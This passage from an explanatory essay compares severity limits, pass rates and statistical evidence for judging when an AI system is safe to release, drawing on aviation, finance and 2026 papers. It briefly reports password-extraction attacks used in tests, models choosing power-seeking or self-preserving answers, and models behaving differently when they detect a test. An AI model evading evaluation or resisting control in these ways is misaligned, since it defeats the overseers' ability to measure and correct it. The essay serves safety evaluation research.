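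In aviation, a design that misses the limit for one catastrophic failure condition doesn't comply, however well it does elsewhere. At Waymo, failing one criterion doesn't automatically block a release. A single event can block one, and this has happened, but the company seldom finds the risk unreasonable because of one failing indicator. Relying on judgement lets the company consider evidence that a formula would leave out, but it also makes it easier to excuse a poor result on one criterion because of a good result on another.

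Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but leaves them out of the paper. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use and then on minimum values. Until the targets are public, an outsider can see that Waymo considers severity but not how strict its targets are. Another company could adopt all twelve criteria, choose lax targets and approve a dangerous car.

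### Proposals for language-model systems

Several 2026 papers propose severity classes for systems built on language models. The most direct response to the problem of pricing an injury comes from Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, short for "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency". They divide failures into those with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, and those without one, such as a severe clinical error. The priced failures go into a calculation of net value per request:

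value delivered − *λ* × (computing + retries + human review + Σ *p*ₖ × *L*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the probability of a failure of type *k*, *L*ₖ is the harm it does, and *λ* converts costs into the same units as value. Each failure without a price gets its own probability limit, which the system has to meet before its net value counts at all. No amount of extra revenue can make up for exceeding a limit on severe injuries.

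With this method, the buyer who couldn't choose between $5 million and $20 million for an injury would instead set a maximum probability, such as one injury per million tasks. The buyer would still be trading money against injuries. Suppose an agent injures someone once in 100,000 tasks, and extra safeguards costing $9 per task would reduce this to once in a million. Over a million tasks, the buyer would pay $9 million to prevent nine injuries. A buyer who insists on the one-in-a-million limit therefore treats preventing an injury as worth at least $1 million.

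Abbas and colleagues want the limits to hold for every affected group, not only on average, and they count harm to everyone a failure affects, not just the operator. They present the framework as conceptual, haven't tested it on a real system, and don't propose numerical limits. In their example of an offline clinical assistant, the tolerance for severe errors is "extremely low", which a hospital would still have to turn into a probability.

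Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, breaks the average loss from failures into three factors:

average loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm.

Each factor needs its own evidence. Tests of the agent give the failure rate, tests of the safeguards show how many failures cause harm, and a study of the consequences gives the severity. For system B, where every failure causes harm, the product is 0.005 × 1 × $20,098, or about $100.49 per task. A safeguard that stopped 90 percent of failures at random would reduce it to about $10.05, but the agent's pass rate would still be 99.5 percent.

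The product is still an average, so it can't distinguish B from C, whose average loss is about $100.50. Srivastava therefore separates expected losses from stressed losses, the losses in a stated severe but plausible scenario. Every severe or irreversible consequence needs at least one such scenario, even if the average loss is low. R-BED also has a separate category for harm that occurs when the system does exactly what it should.

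Unless there is evidence that two safeguards fail independently, Srivastava uses the smaller of their failure probabilities as an upper limit on the chance that both fail. For the agent and checker described earlier, that limit is 1 in 10,000. So far, the only demonstration of R-BED uses an invented refund agent. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test and doesn't claim that the method improves decisions.

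*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) combines all failures into one budget. A critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The budget is 1 point per 1,000 requests for applications such as credit decisions and medical triage, and 5 points for customer service. In 100,000 requests, a medical triage system could therefore have 33 critical failures and stay within its budget.

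These weights make systems A and B look almost the same. If a $100 loss is low severity and a $1,000,000 loss is critical, A uses 2.5 points per 1,000 tasks and B uses 2.75, so both would qualify for customer service. A separate limit on critical failures would disqualify B, but under a single budget a company can offset each additional critical failure by preventing six low-severity ones.

The paper's formula is also more lenient than Bajaj's example suggests. In the example, a credit system has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests. Bajaj reports that it has used 50 percent of its budget and deserves a warning, but by the formula it has used 5 percent, which counts as healthy. Bajaj checked the paper's classification of failure types against 50 incidents, 14 of them invented composites, and an independent engineer reviewed 20 of the incidents and agreed with all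 the labels. Neither check tested the budgets or the weights.

### Thresholds for the largest harms

Leading AI developers also have thresholds for severe harm, but on a much larger scale. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It classifies a model's capabilities as "High" if they could amplify existing routes to such harm and "Critical" if they could create unprecedented ones. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, the model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

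California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a lower boundary. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

OpenAI's definition and California's both separate classes of severity without saying how improbable the worse class must be, so they are not chance constraints and set no bound on average loss. A $100 billion loss with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year averages $10 million a year, while the same loss at 1 in 100 averages $1 billion. A developer could describe either risk as sufficiently minimised. But a probability limit that nobody can support with evidence might only give false confidence, and a developer can measure a model's capabilities more easily than the probability of an unprecedented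 disaster.

The European Union's AI Act also relies on judgement. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until they judge the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The requirement for overall risk covers a gap in limits like the FAA's, where a product with many failure conditions can have a high total risk even if each condition meets its limit. The Act also requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined in advance, but it gives no values for them. A provider that chose a 99.5 percent pass rate as its threshold would still have to judge whether the harm from the remaining 0.5 percent was acceptable.

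### Boundaries and reclassification

Any boundary between classes is partly arbitrary. The hypothetical limits in the table allow losses of $10,000 to occur 100 times as often as losses of $10,001, although the two are practically the same. This is a weak reason to prefer a pass rate, which also depends on a boundary, the one between passing and failing. If a company draws one of several boundaries badly, the other limits still restrict the damage.

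A more serious problem is that companies gain by moving a failure into a milder class. Suppose an agent causes a loss of about $12,000 once in 50,000 tasks, which is 20 times the rate allowed for losses above $10,000. If the company can persuade the buyer that the loss is only $9,500, the agent complies without any change to its behaviour. With a sliding scale like IGEM's, where the permitted probability is inversely proportional to the loss, the lower estimate would raise the permitted probability by only about 26 percent.

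The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a severity classification can matter. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the airplane's nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem. The limit for a major failure condition is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply. In 2018 and 2019, two of the airplanes crashed after false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, and 346 people died.

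The FAA still lets manufacturers put a failure in a milder class because the crew can intervene, but crew intervention can't substitute for good design. Manufacturers must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. An analysis may assume that the crew will succeed if the warning is clear and the workload is reasonable.

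An AI company could use a similar argument to class a dangerous prescription as minor because a physician reviews it first. But if reviewers catch 90 percent of errors, one dangerous prescription in ten still reaches a patient. R-BED prevents this by classing each failure by the harm it would cause without safeguards. A tested safeguard can lower the estimated risk of a failure, but not its severity class. This is a sensible default for AI systems because their safeguards usually have a much shorter track record than an airline crew's.

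A drawback of the strict approach is that a company that can restore a deleted database within minutes would still have to treat the deletion as severe and gather the evidence required for severe failures. The company would also still decide how severe the harm would be without safeguards. Abbas and colleagues point out that operators benefit from loose limits and low estimates of harm, and argue that regulators, independent reviewers or the people at risk should help set both.

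## What tests can establish about each criterion

A pass rate leaves less room for argument than severity classes and estimates of harm do. Once a buyer and a supplier have agreed on a definition of success and a set of representative tasks, anyone can run the system and count its failures without putting a dollar value on an injury or guessing how large the worst losses might be.

### How many tests a pass rate needs

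Suppose a system's true pass rate is 99.5 percent or lower. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all *n* of them is at most 0.995^*n*. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence makes *n* large enough that such a system would get through by luck no more than 5 percent of the time:

0.995^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6.

If a system passes 598 independent tests without a failure, the result supports a pass rate above 99.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. For other small failure rates, the number of failure-free tests needed is about 3 divided by the tolerated rate.

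Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true pass rate of 99.9 percent fails a fifth as often as the buyer allows, but it has a 55 percent chance of passing all 598 tests. The evaluator can reject fewer good systems by running more tests and allowing a few failures. One failure in 947 tests supports the same conclusion, and so do five failures in about 2,100 tests. The 99.9 percent system would pass the 2,100-test version about 98 percent of the time.

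The calculation requires independent tests, but test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a system that handles one variant will usually handle the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction. If the tests come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the evaluator divides the number of tests by

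1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

If tests come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 598 tests provide about as much information as 315 independent ones. The evaluator would need about 1,140 such tests to support the claim that 598 independent tests would support.

### What clean tests leave open about severity

After 598 tests without a failure, the evaluator can conclude that the probability of any loss is at most 0.5 percent. The same limit applies to a loss above $1,000,000 as to a loss of $1, because the tests contained no losses of either size. The average loss per task could therefore be as high as 0.5 percent of the largest possible loss, which is $5,000 if a failure can cost up to $1,000,000.

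System B, which loses $1,000,000 once in 10,000 tasks, has a 94 percent chance of completing 598 tests without a million-dollar failure. To support a limit on such failures, an evaluator needs to run enough tests for them to show up. The next table gives the number of tests needed for the hypothetical limits in the previous section and for the FAA's limit on catastrophic failure conditions.

| Limit on | Highest probability | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
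|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 1 in 200 tasks | 598 |
| Losses above $100 | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 29,956 |
| Losses above $10,000 | 1 in 1 million tasks | About 3 million |
| Losses above $1 million | 1 in 100 million tasks | About 300 million |
| Catastrophic failures in aviation | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | About 3 billion flight hours |

A test in this table is "clean" if any loss stays within the amount in its row, so smaller failures don't count against the system. A severity limit is therefore no harder to test than a pass rate that allows failures with the same probability. If none of 598 tasks loses more than $10,000, the evaluator can conclude that at most 1 task in 200 does. Severity limits take more tests to verify than a 99.5 percent pass rate because buyers want severe failures to be much rarer than the 1 in 200 that this pass rate allows.

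Directly testing for a failure rate below 1 in a billion is impractical, because the 3 billion tests needed would take 95 years at one test per second. Aircraft manufacturers instead combine the measured failure rates of individual parts with an analysis of the design. An AI model has no separate parts whose failure rates engineers could combine this way, although the safeguards around it do have such parts.

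Evaluators can run far fewer tests if they test only the tasks where a severe failure could occur. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, one task in ten was high-stakes, so a limit of 1 severe failure in 10,000 tasks is equivalent to a limit of 1 in 1,000 high-stakes tasks. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 2,995 tests without a severe failure, instead of 29,956. Evaluators need to know which tasks can cause severe failures, because the smaller test will miss any that occur in routine tasks.

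Safeguards are often easier to test than the agent. If a payment limit has to work in 999 of every 1,000 cases, an evaluator can send 2,995 forbidden payments straight to the payment software, without waiting for the agent to make a mistake, and check that it blocks all of them. The attempts should include split orders and any other workaround the evaluator can think of. No number of tests can show that a failure is impossible, so a guarantee like the one superhedging offers has to come from a proof or from the design.

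### Estimating expected shortfall

A count uses every test result, but an estimate of expected shortfall depends mostly on the few worst ones, as Chatrath and colleagues warn in an appendix. At the 99 percent level, the estimate depends on roughly the worst 1 percent of cases, about 7 of the 750 in their clinical audit and fewer than 4 of the 375 they held back for the final test. They recommend reporting the number of cases behind the estimate and, when it is too small, returning a verdict of insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit.

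A small test can badly misestimate expected shortfall. System B's expected shortfall at the 99.5 percent level is $20,098, but a test of 375 tasks never gives an estimate close to that. The worst 0.5 percent of such a test is fewer than two tasks. There is a 96 percent chance that the test contains no million-dollar failure, in which case the estimate is at most $100. Otherwise, the estimate is at least $533,000.

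A margin for error wouldn't necessarily help. Chatrath and colleagues calculate theirs by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results and recalculating the estimate from each. If the results contain no loss above $100, neither will the new samples, so the upper limit of the margin can't exceed $100. A buyer who can tolerate losses of up to $1,000 would seem to be safe, even if the tests had missed larger losses.

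To estimate B's failure rate to within about 10 percent, an evaluator needs to observe roughly 100 failures, which takes about 20,000 tests. Estimating B's average loss with the same precision takes about a million tests, because nearly all of that loss comes from million-dollar failures and the evaluator needs to observe about 100 of them.

Very strict limits are hard to check by counting, too. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, study agents that learn by trial and error under a limit on the probability of exceeding some cost. They calculate the relative variance of different estimates, which is the variance divided by the square of the true value. For *N* runs it is proportional to

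1 ÷ (*p* × *N*) for a count of violations, and 1 ÷ (*ε* × *N*) for expected shortfall,

where *p* is the probability of a violation and *ε* is the fraction of worst cases that the average covers. Both grow without limit as the requirement becomes stricter. Going from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 takes 50 times as many runs for the same relative precision, whichever measure the evaluator uses. Tangri and Calliess also observed both kinds of estimate becoming less stable in a simulation. Their result assumes that losses in the tail don't vary too widely. B's do, which is why its average loss took 50 times as many tests as its failure rate.

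They propose using the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the costs in all runs. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that the cost exceeds a limit *ℓ* above the mean is at most

*σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + (*ℓ* − *μ*)²),

whatever the distribution of costs. To guarantee a probability of at most 2 percent, the limit has to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. Agents trained this way in three simulated environments exceeded their limits in 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 percent of runs on average, within the permitted 2 percent. They also achieved less. In one environment, a simulated robot with a limited battery had to move forward as fast as possible, and the method earned an average reward of 81, compared with 203 for a method based on counting violations. The counting method broke the limit, though, with violations in 3 percent of runs.

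The approach works best when nearly every run causes some loss, such as battery drain. Most of a customer-service agent's tasks cause none, so the mean and standard deviation also depend on rare failures. Assuming a normal distribution would be dangerous. In the battery example, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation understated the probability of a violation by a factor of about 2 million.

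### The finance debate about checking expected shortfall

Banks and regulators test risk models by *backtesting*, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened. Value at risk is easy to backtest because a supervisor only has to count the days when losses exceeded it. If a bank's forecasts are right at the 99 percent level, that should happen on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. Each day gets a one or a zero, like a test case under a pass rate. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) explain that expected shortfall has no equivalent sequence of ones and zeros.

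The difficulty comes from a property called *elicitability*. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters the best average score only when they report its true value. Squared error does this for the mean, and absolute error does it for the median. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009; journal version 2011) showed that value at risk is elicitable and expected shortfall is not.

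An example shows why. Suppose a forecaster must state the average loss in the worst half of cases. One system loses $1 on every task. Another loses $2 on a quarter of its tasks and nothing on the rest. The right answer is $1 for both. If a coin flip decides which system handles each task, an eighth of all tasks lose $2 and half lose $1, so the right answer rises to $1.25. But for any given answer, the forecaster's average score on the mixture is halfway between the average scores on the two systems. If an answer of $1 gets the best score for each system alone, it also gets the best score for the mixture, even though the right answer there is $1.25.

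Expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own, but Fissler and Ziegel's *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves that it is elicitable as a pair with value at risk, so a supervisor can score forecasters who report both. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the scores compare only the pairs. A bank could therefore outscore another because its value at risk forecasts are more accurate, even if its expected shortfall forecasts are less accurate.

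Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, argue that elicitability matters for choosing between models but is almost irrelevant for testing one. They present three backtests of expected shortfall and find them more powerful than the standard Basel test of value at risk. One adds up the losses that exceed value at risk and compares the total with what the forecasts implied. In a later paper, they note that people have always backtested the variance, which isn't elicitable either. Risk.net's article *Backtesting expected shortfall* quotes Acerbi acknowledging that a backtest of expected shortfall always checks value at risk as well, and is perfect only if the forecast of value at risk is perfect.

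Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) suggest in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* backtesting four quantiles instead of expected shortfall, so that supervisors can count violations of each. This works for smooth losses like those of a typical bank, but it would miss system B's million-dollar losses, which lie beyond the 99.99 percent level, unless one of the four quantiles was at least that extreme.

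Another objection to expected shortfall is that its estimate is sensitive to extreme data. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo measured in 2010 how much adding a single observation changes a risk estimate. Suppose 1,000 tests of an agent include five failures that cost $100 each. Adding one failure that costs $1,000,000 leaves value at risk at the 99 percent level at zero, but raises the estimated expected shortfall at the 99.5 percent level from $100 to about $200,000. The researchers also proved that robustness to a single added observation conflicts with the rule that a combined risk should never exceed the sum of the separate risks.

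Emmer and colleagues reply that large losses in finance and insurance are facts, not outliers, and that insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. This is surely right for a real million-dollar failure, since an estimate that ignored it would omit what the buyer most needs to know. The reply is weaker when an AI judge assigns the severity scores, because such judges often exaggerate, as Wang found. One mistaken rating could dominate the estimate, so an evaluator should have a person check every case in the tail, which takes little work because there are so few.

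A buyer deciding whether to release an agent can largely ignore elicitability, because the buyer estimates losses from tests and doesn't need to rank forecasts. Elicitability would matter if a regulator asked developers to predict their own losses and compared the predictions with the outcomes. But none of the replies makes up for a lack of data. System B would produce about 100 failures costing $1 million each in a million tasks, which is plenty for a backtest, but by then customers would have lost about $100 million.

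### Forecasting failures that the tests don't contain

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from how close a system comes to failing. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in one test may get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability* (unrelated to elicitability). It gives evaluators a graded measure of danger even when no test has produced a failure.

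They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the top ten and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. On such a line, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

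Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 900 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, some as small as 100, the share fell to 72 percent. About 34 percent of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model might behave differently in a real task.

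A buyer with severity limits could use this forecast in place of many tests of a particular severe failure. The buyer has to name the failure in advance and be able to measure how close the system came to it. The forecast gives the probability of the failure, not the size of the loss, so the buyer can't use it to discover that a failure thought to cost $100 sometimes costs $1,000,000.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

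A forecast can fail when a dangerous type of prompt is too rare to appear in the sample. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the forecast describes only ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rest.

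One approach is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, researchers repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small sample and a large remainder, use the sample to forecast the worst scores in the remainder, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. On new tasks, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a password experiment and 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced it by factors of less than 6 and about 15, respectively. A version of the forecast-based training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error shrank by a factor of about 1.8.

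A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method blocks changes that would raise a risk score, and with this version the worst-case risk fell sharply. Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks. Developers also need a large set of tasks for training, so the method is most useful when they will go on to make repeated forecasts from small samples.

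### How strong the evidence from red-teaming is

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Kaur calculates how many attempts without a harmful result would justify a release, given how much worse a wrong release is than an unnecessary delay. The evaluator compares two possibilities. Either the system is unsafe, with a harm rate of *p*, or it is acceptable, with half that rate. Each clean test multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

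(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2).

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and a wrong release would do 100 times as much harm as a delay. Releasing the system then does less harm on average than delaying it once the odds that it is unsafe fall below 1 in 100.

| Harm rate of an unsafe system | Clean tests for 95% confidence that the rate is lower | Clean tests if a wrong release costs 100 times as much as a delay |
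|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The calculation accounts for the severity of a failure by weighing how much worse a wrong release is than a delay, but severity affects the number of tests much less than the harm rate does. If a wrong release were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the first row would need about 1,830 tests, only twice its current number. A harm rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. The results also depend on what counts as acceptable. If an acceptable system did no harm, 459 tests would be enough in the first row.

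Kaur compared these figures with eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to give 95 percent confidence about harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but none is large enough for harm that occurs once in 1,000. Kaur argues that for still rarer harms, evaluators should stop asking for bigger test suites and look for other kinds of evidence.

A single harmful answer can also be evidence for or against a system's safety, depending on the harm rate that would make it unsafe. In a test of 520 prompts, a system with an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five harmful answers, so seeing only one is evidence that the system is safer than that. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, while a test with no harmful answers barely changes them.

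Skilled attackers may provide far more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as from 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If it instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable systems, finding nothing would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. So the success rate against unsafe systems, which is the figure red teams usually report, isn't enough to judge a campaign.

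To measure that success rate, the evaluator has to run the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. A campaign counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the previous answers. Counting a hundred prompts as a hundred independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

### When test cases differ from real use

These sample sizes are valid only if the test cases resemble the tasks the system will get in use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical, the test prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries. These prompts could still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which may look nothing like ordinary queries, but no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

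Without some assumption about how test cases relate to real use, a clean test gives no limit at all on the failure rate in use. An evaluator can make the assumption explicit by estimating the share *s* of real tasks that the tests don't represent. If the tests support a failure rate of at most *ε* on the other tasks, the overall rate is at most

(1 − *s*) × *ε* + *s*,

because the system could fail on every unrepresented task. With 598 clean tests and 2 percent of tasks unrepresented, the limit rises from 0.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. A stricter limit is much more fragile. If the tests support a rate of 1 in 10,000 but just 1 task in 1,000 is of a kind they left out, the limit on the overall rate is about 11 times higher. More tests of the same kind would not bring it below 1 in 1,000.

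Forecasts of rare failures have the same problem. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled only from the mildest family of password attacks and tested the forecast on the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with samples from both groups reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but a developer can do this only after seeing the kinds of attack that users will try. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of tasks can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme cases.

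Attackers make the mismatch worse by changing their prompts when a system blocks the old ones, and some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test cases from past use or a small trial release, then updating the forecasts with real queries once the system is in service. The company could then track the highest elicitation probability so far to gauge how close the system is to a particular failure, and halt the system before that failure occurs.
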